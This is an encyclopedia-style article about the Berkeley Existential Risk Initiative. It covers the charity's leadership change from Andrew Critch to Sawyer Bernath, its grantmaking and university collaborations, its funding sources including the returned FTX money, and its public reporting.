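# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's change of leadership from Andrew Critch to Sawyer Bernath

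## How did BERI's leadership pass from Andrew Critch to Sawyer Bernath?

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US charity that gives free practical help, such as hiring engineers and running workshops, to university research groups working on existential risk. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who researches the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), founded it in 2017 and led it for about three years. Around the start of 2020, he passed the daily leadership to Sawyer Bernath, whom BERI had hired in 2019, and stayed on as a volunteer with the title of president.

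An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and severe damage to humanity's prospects. BERI, a charity, began with the risk from AI because its leaders had experience in that area. Its first partner was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, that looks for ways to control advanced AI systems and align their behaviour with human values. Critch, BERI's founder, was employed at CHAI as a research scientist.

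### Help that universities find hard to buy

*Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a note on a July 2017 grant, explains why Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, backed BERI. The grantmaker's impression was that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on technical, administrative and other support. For example, a university research group may have the money for a web developer or an event planner and still struggle to hire one.

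BERI responded by doing the hiring itself, following a procedure described in its successful grant proposal (BERI, 2017). A researcher brought BERI a task, and the executive director judged how much it mattered and whether someone else would do it anyway. BERI then found a contractor, usually for a trial of about two months before any larger project. As a small charity, BERI could make these decisions quickly and had few restrictions on what it could pay for.

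CHAI's first conference, in 2017, is an example of the kind of gap BERI meant to fill. CHAI arranged it at short notice and outside office hours, when university staff were not available to set it up, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also lent CHAI a contract web developer to maintain its website, which a student, Smitha Milli, had been doing. Milli said the developer usually finished requests the same day.

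Some of the work suited outsiders better than academics. Young researchers build their careers on papers and get little credit for releasing a centre's software or reproducing someone else's published result, whereas a contractor who wants a job in industry can show such work to employers.

All of this comes from people with a stake in it. BERI was asking for money, the testimonials in its proposal came from people it had helped or hoped to help, and BERI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's note before publication. Neither document gives a figure for how long Berkeley would have taken to make the same hire. The argument is still plausible, and the conference is at least one concrete example.

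BERI incorporated in February 2017 and had about $50,000, including pledges and a $5,000 loan, when it applied to Open Philanthropy for funding. It asked for $162,490 to run its core operations for a year and a half and $241,400 to hire contractors for CHAI over the same period. Open Philanthropy recommended the full $403,890, but not the further $245,810 that BERI had listed as a stretch goal. BERI continued to receive money for services throughout Critch's time. According to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a grant page from Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, BERI received $250,000 in January 2019 to hire machine learning engineers for CHAI.

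### BERI as a grantmaker

In its 2017 proposal, BERI offered researchers administrative, logistical and technical support, and "occasionally financial support". Within half a year, financial support was the largest of these in dollars. BERI announced a grants programme in September 2017. In December, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and philanthropist who helped build Skype, gave the programme about $5 million, about twelve times what Open Philanthropy had provided in July. The best chronology of this period is Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which Issa Rice compiled mainly from BERI's own blog and reports.

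The programme's first two grants, of $100,000 each, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. In November 2017 BERI approved $20,000 for a conference on AI, ethics and society, run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning and decision-making techniques, received the most, with $1 million in about four months: $100,000 in December 2017, $800,000 in January 2018 to help it buy a permanent venue, and $100,000 soon afterwards for a new version of LessWrong, an online forum.

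Critch had co-founded CFAR and been a research fellow at MIRI until 2017. Much of the early money therefore went to organisations he had been part of. BERI took some steps on oversight. Critch wrote publicly about ethics and growth in October 2017, and in January 2018 BERI incorporated the BERI Support Fund as a separate body. Timelines Wiki says the fund increased oversight of grants, but its entry includes the editorial query "how?", which seems a reasonable question.

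BERI continued to make grants on a similar scale. In the year to November 2019 it gave away $1,615,933, mostly to large organisations in the field, including $600,000 to MIRI. By then it judged other people's plans and sent them money as a grantmaker, and handled contracts, payroll and recruitment for nearby researchers as a service charity. A volunteer with a full-time job elsewhere led both efforts.

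### From hiring to handover

Critch had allowed for a successor from the beginning. In 2017 BERI asked for money to hire a part-time deputy because Critch, its executive director and "also a full-time AI Safety researcher", wanted to spend at most one day a week managing the charity. BERI added in its proposal that the deputy might later replace him. It is unclear whether BERI had this post in mind when it hired Bernath two years later.

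Bernath came from manufacturing. According to the biography *Sawyer Bernath* from FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation on whose board he sits, he has a physics degree from Tufts University and had been a production manager at Research Electro Optics and head of production at Modular Robotics. By his own later account, BERI hired him around 2019. In July 2022, while recruiting a deputy director, he described the job as BERI's first "core" hire since his own three years earlier. Core staff are the few people who run BERI itself, as opposed to those it employs inside a research group. His starting title is unknown.

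In August 2019 BERI announced a plan for one or more separate teams to take over its part in Tallinn's grants to charities. Critch, who had been central to making the grants, would oversee the handover and probably keep advising Tallinn independently. BERI understood that Tallinn would keep giving in the same area through other organizations. The announcement was public by 27 August, the date of a link to it in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a topic page on the EA Forum, which is a discussion site about how to do the most good.

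BERI kept some of its grantmaking. It would still administer grants to individuals when the grants were part of one of its collaborations, which were standing arrangements to help particular research groups. It had not decided whether to seek money from Tallinn for another open competition for individuals, like the one it held in autumn 2018.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a new body, took over Tallinn's grants to organisations. It began in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from BERI's programme for organisations, money that had originally come from Tallinn. SFF was a donor-advised fund, an account at a larger charity whose advisers recommend where the money should go. It held two rounds of grants before the end of the year. The first distributed $880,000 among six organisations, including $280,000 to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, $260,000 to LessWrong, and grants to CFAR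 and the Future of Life Institute, both early grantees of BERI. The second was open to written applications and funded a much wider range of projects, with 28 recipients.

SFF was a separate fund with a different procedure, which Critch helped design and which combined the judgements of many evaluators. But its first advisors were the members of BERI's board, so for the first year or so after the move, BERI's directors still advised on the grants, even though the grants were no longer BERI's.

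The change of leader followed within months. In January 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 of general support to help BERI establish new collaborations, a side of the charity that Bernath later expanded. In February Critch published a post for BERI titled "Board and Staff Changes", which the EA Forum page cites for Bernath's leadership. A search for the title finds no copy of the post, so its wording and any reason Critch may have given are missing from the public record. Nothing else documents why the change happened when it did.

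### 2019 or 2020?

Sources give two dates for the start of Bernath's leadership. FAR.AI's *Sawyer Bernath* lists him as executive director of BERI from 2019 to 2024, while the EA Forum page describes him as having run BERI "since 2020".

Bernath added the later date himself on 20 July 2022, along with the reference to Critch's post, according to the page's edit history on the EA Forum. Earlier versions had named Critch as founder and did not mention Bernath. In the same edit, Bernath removed a description of BERI as a body that takes on "ethical and legal responsibility" for important projects and replaced it with the text about the university groups and free services.

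That makes 2020 the better supported of the two, since the man concerned wrote it within a few years of the event and tied it to a dated document. Other evidence is consistent with 2020. At least one outside reviewer of AI safety charities still described Critch as BERI's leader at the end of 2019. Bernath's earliest post on the EA Forum's BERI page, a call for new collaborators, dates from May 2020. Critch's post on that page, from December 2018, was a request for information about three organisations that BERI might fund.

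Bernath probably joined in mid-2019 and took charge by February 2020. The FAR.AI biography probably applies his later title to his whole time at BERI, as short biographies often do. The sources do not rule out that he became executive director in late 2019, before the public announcement.

The gap of a few months matters mainly because BERI gave up Tallinn's grants during it. If Bernath was already executive director in August 2019, the decision to stop most grantmaking could count as his. If he took over in 2020, the decision had been made before he arrived in the role. The August notice supports the second account, because it described Critch as the person in charge of the move and the person behind the grants.

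### Did Critch go back to research?

Critch never left research while leading BERI, so stepping down was not a return to it. By his own account, he worked full-time at CHAI from 2017 to 2021, which covers all of his time as BERI's leader and more than a year after it. This fits what BERI told Open Philanthropy in 2017, that its director had a full-time research job and one day a week to spare.

After the handover, in June 2020, Critch published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* with Krueger (Critch and Krueger, 2020). The report examines what existential risks humanity might face from AI in the next century and by what principles today's technical research could address them. Critch gave CHAI as his affiliation. But the report appeared only four months after "Board and Staff Changes", and work on it had very likely begun while he was still running BERI, so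 it is weak evidence that the handover freed him to write it.

Critch left full-time research in spring 2022 to become full-time chief executive of Encultured AI, a company he had co-founded in 2021, and cut his work at CHAI to about one day a week. Encultured started out in video games. Critch and his co-founder, Nick Hay, wanted to build a game world that people would enjoy and that researchers could use to test ideas about AI safety. In December 2023, he still described himself as Encultured's chief executive in his biography for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI's *Andrew CRITCH*, 2023).

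The company has since moved into medicine and does business as HealthcareAgents. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it now advocates for patients to get early access to healthcare services that use AI. In the six years after he gave up BERI's daily leadership, Critch continued to work mainly on research for roughly the first two years, then mainly on a business.

Critch did not leave BERI either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes him as a volunteer who serves as its president. It also calls him a co-founder, while other accounts call him the sole founder. It is unclear how much time he gives the charity, because he has published two undated figures, about an hour a week and about an hour a month. One may be from an earlier year. Both are well below the limit of a day a week that he set in 2017, and neither would be enough to manage a charity with staff.

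By the same account, Critch gives more attention to SFF than to BERI. He reports spending about two hours a week as an adviser to the fund and about three more as a director of Survival and Flourishing .Com, a company that supports its work. BERI gave SFF its first $2 million or so, but by July 2022 BERI had received more than $1.6 million from SFF, according to the EA Forum page. SFF leaves its recommendations to a regularly changing group of independent assessors, so Critch's post as adviser does not by itself let him pick the recipients. However, he is president of BERI, which depends in part on a fund he set up and still advises.

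## How did BERI's priorities and collaborations change under Bernath?

Under Bernath, BERI stopped running a grants programme alongside its services and concentrated on helping university research groups. It later marked the grants programme as discontinued on its website and described free support for university groups as its main strategy. In May 2020, soon after Bernath took over, BERI could name three universities where it had helped research groups. By January 2024 it was working with 37 groups around the world.

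BERI's new direction started with a fairly small grant of $150,000, which Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2020. The grant was for general support, so BERI could use it to try out partners that had no donor of their own. Open Philanthropy's three earlier grants had all paid, wholly or partly, for work with CHAI. The most recent of them, for $705,000, was nearly five times as large.

### Open calls and trial collaborations

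BERI began by collaborating with CHAI, where its founder worked, but Bernath looked for new partners publicly. In *BERI seeking new collaborators*, posted on the EA Forum on 6 May 2020, he invited applications from university research groups and individual researchers. Their projects had to be "long-termist", meaning aimed at improving the distant future. COVID-19 had just closed many campuses, and he offered to help people try new ways of getting things done.

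He repeated the call in April 2021 and May 2022, and again in July 2023 with Elizabeth Cooper, by then his deputy. The first call had no closing date, while the later ones gave applicants about six or seven weeks. By the time of *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* (2023), Cooper and Bernath had dropped the word "longtermist" and asked for academics whose research fitted BERI's mission. BERI did not explain in any of the calls how it would choose between applicants.

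BERI's help was free to successful applicants. It bought them equipment, software and food, gave them an Uber account for travel and hired experts to support their research. In *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, Cooper and Bernath described this help as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". Open Philanthropy had given much the same reason for backing BERI in 2017.

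From 2020, groups could collaborate with BERI on a trial basis. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which runs research and teaching on existential risk at Stanford University, began a trial in August 2020. In May 2021 BERI announced that SERI would become a "main collaboration", the first trial partner to do so. The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on existential risk, had just given BERI $60,000 for this collaboration, as Gertler reported in *EA Organization Updates* (2021).

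The Stanford case suggests that a trial was a limited period of help paid for from BERI's general funds, while a main collaboration was longer and had dedicated funding. In *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration fund*, Teesside University lists an eleven-month project on the existential risks of AI that ran from January to December 2021. This may have been another trial, though the university doesn't call it one.

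If trials did depend on general funds, those funds limited how many groups BERI could accept. Consistent with this, Open Philanthropy later recommended $70,000 so that BERI could take on a larger group of university partners in 2024. Longterm Wiki, which copies Open Philanthropy's records, dates the grant to October 2023.

### How fast did BERI grow?

In July 2022, Bernath wrote in *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* that BERI was working with 22 research groups. Eighteen months later, Cooper put the number at 37 in *BERI's 2024 Goals and Predictions*. She added that BERI had taken on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any previous year.

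The two counts look comparable, since both cover groups that BERI was working with at the time. Cooper specified university groups and Bernath wrote only of research groups, but BERI's calls were limited to people with a university affiliation. The counts don't measure scale, however, since a laboratory that needed some software and a few train tickets counts as much as CHAI, for which BERI handled millions of dollars.

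BERI also published a running total of its support in the calls for collaborators. It claimed over $1 million in May 2020, over $4 million in May 2022 and over $6 million in July 2023. Bernath made the first claim about three months after the change of leader, so nearly all of that first million must date from Critch's time. On these figures, BERI provided roughly $300,000 of support a year in its first three years and about $1.5 million a year in the next two.

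That is a large increase, but the totals are rough. Each is a minimum, and BERI did not define "administrative and operational support" in the calls. In 2020 and in *BERI is seeking new collaborators (2022)*, Bernath counted support for longtermist projects. The 2023 total covered "a variety of projects", which could be a slightly wider category. The totals probably include hardware and wages that donors paid for, and if so, one big purchase could account for much of a year's growth.

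By July 2022, BERI's income was much higher than the $4 million of support that Bernath had claimed two months earlier. According to the EA Forum page, it had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and about $5 million from smaller funders, in addition to the $1.6 million from SFF, for a total of about $17 million. Part of the difference is money that BERI had passed on as grants under Critch.

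### What did the money pay for?

CHAI remained the largest partner. In November 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended the two-year, $705,000 grant, which covered one year of support for machine learning researchers whom BERI would hire and two years of Open Philanthropy's support for CHAI. Bernath therefore inherited this work. The later grant, for $1,126,160, was for BERI to help set up a computing cluster for CHAI's own use, buy further computing resources and hire a part-time system administrator. Open Philanthropy does not date this grant, except to say that it followed the November 2019 one.

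In 2017 BERI lent CHAI a web developer. The research cluster it later bought for CHAI cost nearly three times as much as BERI's entire first Open Philanthropy grant. In both cases, CHAI decided what it needed, a donor paid, and BERI handled the hiring or buying.

At Stanford, BERI paid stipends to students in SERI's summer research fellowship, which matches them with mentors who work on existential risk. Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 for the stipends in March 2021 and later added $400,000 for the programme. It had also supported SERI separately in January 2021. Open Philanthropy did not say why it sent the stipends through BERI, but it was probably because a small charity can pay a group of summer students more easily than a university can.

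SERI ran the fellowship, and BERI paid these stipends. BERI had kept this kind of payment to individuals when it gave up Tallinn's grants.

The third large example is research on AI standards with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a research centre at Berkeley. Standards are agreed technical and management practices, such as a company's procedure for identifying an AI system's risks before releasing it. Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 for BERI, probably in July 2021, to support the development and use of standards that might reduce the risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy supported the work again in April 2022. A further $713,000, which Longterm Wiki dates to February 2024, was for risk management frameworks and the analysis of standards.

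In both 2021 and 2024, Open Philanthropy made a second grant for related work directly to the centre. It funded both the university and BERI, presumably because each could pay for things that the other could not.

Other projects were much smaller. Open Philanthropy recommended $59,400 through BERI for the InterACT Laboratory, a Berkeley group under Anca Dragan that studies how AI systems can work with and around people. In June 2022 it recommended a grant for Samuel Bowman's team at New York University to build a dataset and methods for research on aligning language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Longterm Wiki now lists that grant at $40,000 over three years.

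### How Tallinn's money still reached BERI's partners

BERI handed Tallinn's grantmaking to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2019, but soon began receiving his money again on SFF's recommendation. In the first half of 2020, SFF recommended $20,000 from Tallinn for a "BERI/CSER Collaboration" with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. SFF had already given the centre $90,000 in 2019, either directly to the university or through its American fundraising charity. The centre could now also have SFF money sent to BERI, which would spend it on the centre's behalf.

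More partners followed. For SERI, SFF recommended $125,000 to Stanford University in the second half of 2020, and then $347,000 to BERI in the first half of 2021, as SERI's trial was ending. Between 2020 and 2023 SFF recommended $2.92 million for collaborations that carried BERI's name:

| Research group | Years | Amount recommended to BERI |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, Berkeley | 2021–2023 | $1,297,000 |
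| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Berkeley | 2023 | $522,000 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2021 | $495,000 |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | 2021 | $347,000 |
| Autonomous Learning Laboratory, Massachusetts | 2022 | $150,000 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2020–2021 | $57,000 |
| Safe Robotics Laboratory, Princeton | 2023 | $52,000 |

Tallinn gave about 90% of this, and Jed McCaleb, an American programmer who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, gave the rest. The CHAI figure may be too low. CHAI (2020) announced another $247,000 from SFF for its collaboration with BERI, but SFF lists the same sum as general support for BERI.

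Tallinn was therefore still paying for much of BERI's work, but BERI's role in allocating his money had changed. In 2018 BERI's leaders had decided which organisations should get it. Under Bernath, BERI and its partners competed for it, and SFF's recommenders, who assess applications, compared them with the other applicants. According to the *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the fund's procedure favours projects that "at least one recommender is excited to fund" over projects that all of them like, so one enthusiastic recommender could be enough for a collaboration to receive money.

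This gave Bernath less power than Critch had over where Tallinn's money went. It also removed the most obvious conflict of interest from BERI's own work, although Critch kept a role at both BERI and SFF.

### Core and embedded staff

Very few people ran BERI during this period. Between Bernath's arrival in 2019 and his search for a deputy in 2022, BERI hired only staff embedded in the research groups. *BERI's 2024 Goals and Predictions* describes the full-time core staff before 2023 as "a solo effort".

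In November 2021, BERI advertised one of the embedded posts, for a software engineer at the Autonomous Learning Laboratory of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The engineer was to write a library for Seldonian algorithms, machine learning methods that let users set limits on unsafe or unfair behaviour and that keep to those limits with high probability. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for at least the first year.

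BERI's later job advertisement *Program Manager, AI Evaluation* shows how separate such staff are from BERI's management. The ten-month post, starting in September 2025, involved running a 150-hour course for 40 students, partly in Valencia, Spain. The course's academic directors would set the work. The list of duties describes BERI as "our operations partner", with which the manager should coordinate budgets, expenses and contracts.

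Cooper became deputy director in about April 2023, some nine months after the search began. In *BERI is Hiring* (2024), she published a breakdown of her working time over the previous twelve months:

- 35% on direct support for university groups, including regular calls, recruitment, payments and purchases;
- 23% on general management and administration;
- 15% on finance;
- 8% on reports, blog posts and other external communications;
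- 5% on professional development; and
- 14% on everything else, including fundraising, personnel matters and travel.

About a third of the deputy's time went directly to the groups. Most of the rest went to running the charity, though some of that work, such as budgeting, also served the groups. Cooper had a background in accounting and took on more of the finance work than BERI had planned. She wrote that about half of the work at BERI was unplanned: new requests from collaborators, new ideas and postponed tasks. In one two-week period she made 80 entries in her time records, the shortest for one minute.

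BERI had 22 partner groups and one full-time manager in 2022. In early 2024 it had 37 groups and two managers, so its core staff had grown slightly faster than its list of partners. Having so few managers kept costs low, but if either left, the charity would lose half of the people who knew how to run it.

### BERI after Bernath

Bernath stepped down as executive director in 2024, according to his FAR.AI biography. The exact date and his reasons are unclear. In October 2024 Cooper, who succeeded him, still wrote of near-daily meetings with "our ED", but she was already advertising for a new deputy to help her carry on the work, which suggests that they had agreed on the succession by then. Like Critch, Bernath kept a role at the charity, and he describes himself on his EA Forum profile as BERI's secretary and a board member.

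BERI's work has since spread beyond university groups. On an earlier version of its homepage, BERI called collaboration with these groups its "primary focus". As of 2026, it gives equal place to fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives donations for a project without charitable status and handles the project's money, contracts and legal compliance.

BERI had already started to do this under Bernath. In 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) named BERI as the charity that would receive $270,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2023 BERI was to receive $345,000 for the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which trains new AI safety researchers and had grown out of SERI. By the next year MATS had its own charity and received SFF money directly.

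By 2026, hosted projects and independent research groups were receiving more of SFF's grant money to BERI than the older kind of collaboration. That year the fund recommended about $2.4 million to BERI for five such projects and groups, before matching pledges, including $1.4 million for the Oxford China Policy Lab. It recommended $57,000 for the partnership with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, the only grant that year labeled as a BERI collaboration. It also recommended $549,000 in general support for BERI itself, more than twice the 2020 amount.

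BERI's exact current size is unclear. Its 2026 homepage lists both more than 150 and over 115 "groups and projects supported", and both appear to be totals since 2017. Elsewhere, BERI has reported 115 active collaborations in 15 countries. These figures include sponsored projects outside universities, and some may include finished work, so comparing them with the 37 university groups of January 2024 would not give a reliable measure of growth.

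The homepage also lists more than $33 million in "program spending since 2017". This is a broader measure than the $6 million of administrative and operational support that BERI claimed in 2023, and it probably includes grants made under Critch. Even so, BERI is clearly handling far more money than it did when Bernath took over.

BERI's core staff is still small, and in 2026 Cooper was looking for a deputy again. BERI described the new deputy in its advertisement as the executive director's "long-term successor", who should be able to run the charity alone within one to two years. In 2017, BERI had also raised the possibility that Critch's deputy would succeed him. The new deputy's time is divided almost as it was in Cooper's old job, with 35% for directly supporting collaborations, but the deputy must also manage sponsorship agreements and employment rules in several countries. BERI expects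 to hire several more people within a year.

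## What did BERI tell the public about its work, and how much does it show?

Under Critch, BERI published frequent short updates, mostly about its grants and donations. Under Bernath, it moved to annual reports, made predictions about the year ahead and published a survey of the researchers it helped. Most of this reporting covers what BERI did and spent. The survey, from January 2022, is the best public evidence of whether BERI's help made a difference.

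### From frequent updates to annual reports

In its 2017 proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI promised to record the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, the hours its contractors worked and how satisfied the researchers were. Funders could see these records in confidence, but BERI did not at first plan to post them on its website. It warned that its results were hard to predict, partly because its job was to respond to needs as they came up. But it expected researchers to feel satisfied and supported, and considered this "a useful proxy for success" to the extent that it trusted its own choice of whom to help.

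BERI published news of its work on a blog, which it started in September 2017. It posted an activity update for each month from October to January, then a joint one for February and March 2018. The December update covered Tallinn's donation, two others of $100,000 each, a grant to CFAR and a tool that BERI had commissioned for turning Google Docs into blog posts. Readers could learn within weeks where large sums had gone. The chronology on Timelines Wiki stops in April 2018, so it doesn't show how often BERI reported in the last two years of Critch's leadership.

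BERI also issued a semi-annual report in August 2017. An online catalogue dates BERI's *Semi-annual report* to 2018, but this is probably the same document with the wrong year. According to the catalogue's machine-written summary, the report covers research assistance, possible donations of property, building internal operations and a plan to give researchers personal assistants. These sound like the activities of a charity a few months old, and the summary includes nothing about the large grants BERI was making by 2018.

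BERI's annual reports began with 2020, Bernath's first year in charge. The charity's *Transparency* web page, which collects its official documents, links to a report for each year from 2020 to 2023 and describes the reports as "qualitative summaries" of all BERI's activities. It lists none for 2017, 2018 or 2019.

### Predictions and goals

BERI's reports for 2020 and 2021 ended with predictions about its activities in the following year, although in 2017 it had told Open Philanthropy that predicting was difficult. For 2024 the charity added a list of goals, which BERI (2024) presented as a challenge to itself and as support for its "commitment to transparency and accountability". Missing a goal is more embarrassing than getting a prediction wrong, because a goal commits the charity's leaders to a result, whereas a prediction shows how well they understand their own organisation.

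Either kind of list is useful to outsiders only if BERI later reports the results, and it is unclear whether BERI did. The posts on the EA Forum page about BERI include no review of the 2024 goals. A review would probably appear in an annual report for 2024, but BERI's list of annual reports still ended with 2023 when it updated its donor list in July 2025. The practice may also have lapsed for a year, because BERI mentioned predictions only in its 2020 and 2021 reports, not in its 2022 report.

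### Accounts and donors

BERI is more thorough about its legal and financial documents. Its transparency page links to its articles of incorporation, its application for tax-exempt status, its bylaws (which include a conflict of interest policy) and a code of conduct for employees and contractors. It also links to BERI's annual tax returns, which show the pay of staff and board members. People can make complaints about harassment or discrimination anonymously to a mediator outside BERI.

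BERI provides audited financial statements for 2017 and for 2020 to 2023. For 2019 it has only reviewed statements, meaning that an accountant asked questions and checked that the figures were plausible but did not test them as an auditor would. For 2018 it lists no statements. Those two years were important because BERI was giving away Tallinn's money in 2018 and handed his grantmaking to SFF in 2019. Tax returns give the basic totals for both years, but without the assurance of an audit. Critch led BERI for most of this period, although Bernath was probably in charge by the time the accountant reviewed the 2019 figures.

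BERI's tax returns contain details that are hard to find elsewhere. According to the 2024 return, republished on the website Civic Intelligence, BERI spent $7,565,461 that year: $7,148,128 on programmes, $413,157 (about 5.5%) on management and $4,176 on fundraising. The return matches these expenses to audited statements, so BERI had its 2024 accounts audited, even though its own list stopped at 2023.

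The largest grant in BERI's 2024 return is $1,521,400 to MATS, a programme BERI had once hosted. The grant was a fifth of BERI's spending for the year, and some or all of it was probably money BERI had been holding for MATS. Transfers like this make it hard to interpret the more than $33 million in programme spending reported on BERI's homepage, because that total counts a grant passed on to another charity in the same way as the wages of an engineer whom BERI hired and managed.

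BERI also publishes a list of donors, but it names only those who have given explicit permission. It combines everyone else's donations into one total for each year. Some of the unnamed donors prefer privacy, and BERI acknowledges that it either did not contact many of the others or got no reply. Outsiders therefore cannot use the list to check for every possible conflict of interest, which matters because BERI's president advises one of its main funders.

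For the donors it does include, the list can be more informative than official records. BERI tries to name the person behind a gift, such as the adviser to a donor-advised fund, even when the legal donor is a larger institution, while tax filings name the institution. Grantable, a database built from those filings, shows $19.6 million in grants to BERI between 2020 and 2024, of which $12.9 million came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That foundation manages funds for many wealthy people, so its name alone does not identify whose money it was.

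Outside checks on BERI's reporting are fairly shallow. Charity Navigator, which rates US charities, gives BERI full marks for having an audit oversight committee, having a records policy and putting its tax form online. It takes this information from BERI's own tax form for 2024, and none of it concerns results. Cause IQ, another database, listed BERI's California charity registration as "delinquent", based on state data from 5 March 2025. Charities often get this status for late or missing paperwork. The entry gives no reason, and BERI may have resolved the matter since.

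### What collaborators said in 2022

In January 2022 BERI surveyed people it had helped and published the results, including the kind of satisfaction data that in 2017 it had planned to keep private. It wrote to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations at the time. It deliberately favoured people it had helped recently. Of the 58, 47 had received help in 2021, and the rest had worked particularly closely with BERI before then. The survey was anonymous, and 28 people replied.

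BERI asked them to think about their own projects that had received its help and to estimate three percentages. On average, they reported that:

- 35% of the projects would probably not have happened without BERI;
- 54% would still have happened, but more slowly or with more of their own time or effort; and
- 1% became slower or more difficult because of BERI.

The first two figures leave about 11% of projects that would have gone ahead just as easily without BERI, assuming people answered the two questions consistently.

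The third figure depends on one person's answer. Of the 23 people who answered that question, 22 put the share at zero and one put it at 20%. The average is therefore about 0.9%, which BERI rounded up. Even if the five people who skipped the question had all answered 20%, the average would have been only about 4%. Few of those who replied thought that BERI had got in their way.

The 35% is much less certain. Thirty people did not reply, and those who valued the help were probably more likely to answer. The average for all 58 would be about 17% if none of the 30 had a project that depended on BERI, and about 69% if all of them did. BERI's choice of whom to ask may also have raised the figure, since people with recent or close contact probably benefited more from its help.

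BERI also averaged people's answers to describe projects, a problem it acknowledged in a footnote. If one researcher had 19 projects that didn't need BERI and another had a single project that would have failed without it, their answers would average 50%, but only one project in 20 would have depended on BERI. The survey did not ask how many projects each person had, so this can't be corrected.

The answers are also guesses about what would have happened otherwise. A researcher who got a quick purchase through BERI may not know whether the university would eventually have managed it or another charity would have helped. People who receive free help also have a reason to speak well of it, although anonymity should have reduced the pressure to do so. A project could have depended entirely on BERI without reducing existential risk. The survey did not cover whether projects reduced that risk,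 which is much harder to determine.

BERI also published ten written replies about what people liked, which help explain the numbers. Most were about speed, friendliness and how little administration people had to do themselves. One person described the alternatives as "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". Five of the ten praised their contact at BERI, whose name BERI removed. Bernath was the only full-time core staff member at the time, so he was probably the contact in at least some cases.

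Only two of the four replies about what people disliked were real complaints. One person found BERI's advice "generally 90% good but sometimes not" and thought it would sometimes have been better to follow their own intuition. Another had left an organisation, no longer qualified for BERI's support and had to move operations elsewhere, and would have liked BERI to help for longer. BERI's later work with projects outside universities might have suited this person. Of the other two, one wished there were more of BERI and one could not think of anything to dislike. BERI left out one comment because it could not be made anonymous, and did not indicate whether it was favourable.

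The survey cannot show whether BERI became more useful after the change of leader. Most of the people surveyed had received help in 2021, and BERI had chosen not to publish its earlier records of satisfaction, so there is no figure from Critch's time to compare with.

### The FTX money

BERI faced a test of its openness when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. FTX's philanthropic arm had launched a grantmaker, the Future Fund, in February 2022. Prosecutors accused FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Some grantees tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI (2023)).

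By July 2022, BERI had received $100,000 from the Future Fund, a small part of its income. The figure was public before FTX collapsed. The edit history of the EA Forum page shows that another editor had added it and that Bernath kept it when he rewrote the page.

On the day of FTX's bankruptcy, Bernath posted *Under what conditions should FTX grantees voluntarily return their grants?* under the name sawyer (2022). He asked whether it could be right to give the money back even if the law did not require it. He wanted to discuss this before the facts were settled, because he thought grantees would be tempted to find reasons for keeping their grants. The account is almost certainly Bernath's, since it was also used for BERI's calls for collaborators and its owner referred to "the money BERI received".

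Ten minutes later he gave his own tentative answer. If the money had come from conduct he considered immoral, he thought he would return it, "even if that meant cancelling the projects it funded". But he did not know where to draw the line, or how to tell whether BERI's share came from FTX's honest profits or its dishonest ones.

Other people on the forum disagreed about what grantees owed. Brad West argued that they should keep the money unless the law required otherwise, because their work would do more good with it than a typical FTX customer would. A commenter called Jason compared an unspent grant to a stolen car, which still belongs to its owner even if the thief has given it to a friend. Geoffrey Miller warned that a grantee who returned the money too early might send it to the wrong place and have to pay again. Bernath had a similar concern. He doubted that FTX's foundation had really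 been separate from the company, and thought it would be "pretty bad" to return the money to the people who had done wrong.

On 12 February 2024, fifteen months later, Cooper announced on the forum that BERI had returned all of its FTX funds. BERI linked to a longer post on its website about the settlement proceedings and said that other recipients on the forum might face similar claims. Because BERI repaid the money through a settlement, the outcome does not show whether it would have done so voluntarily, which was the question Bernath had asked. The repayment is consistent with his answer, though.

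Other charities reached different terms. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had received $1.5 million of FTX's money through the New Ventures Fund. GiveWell and the fund agreed to repay half each, less costs, and GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024. The US arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed many effective altruism projects, agreed to repay all $22.5 million it had received in 2022, according to *Habryka's quick takes*. BERI didn't say in its forum notice how much it returned. If it received nothing more from FTX after July 2022, the amount was $100,000.
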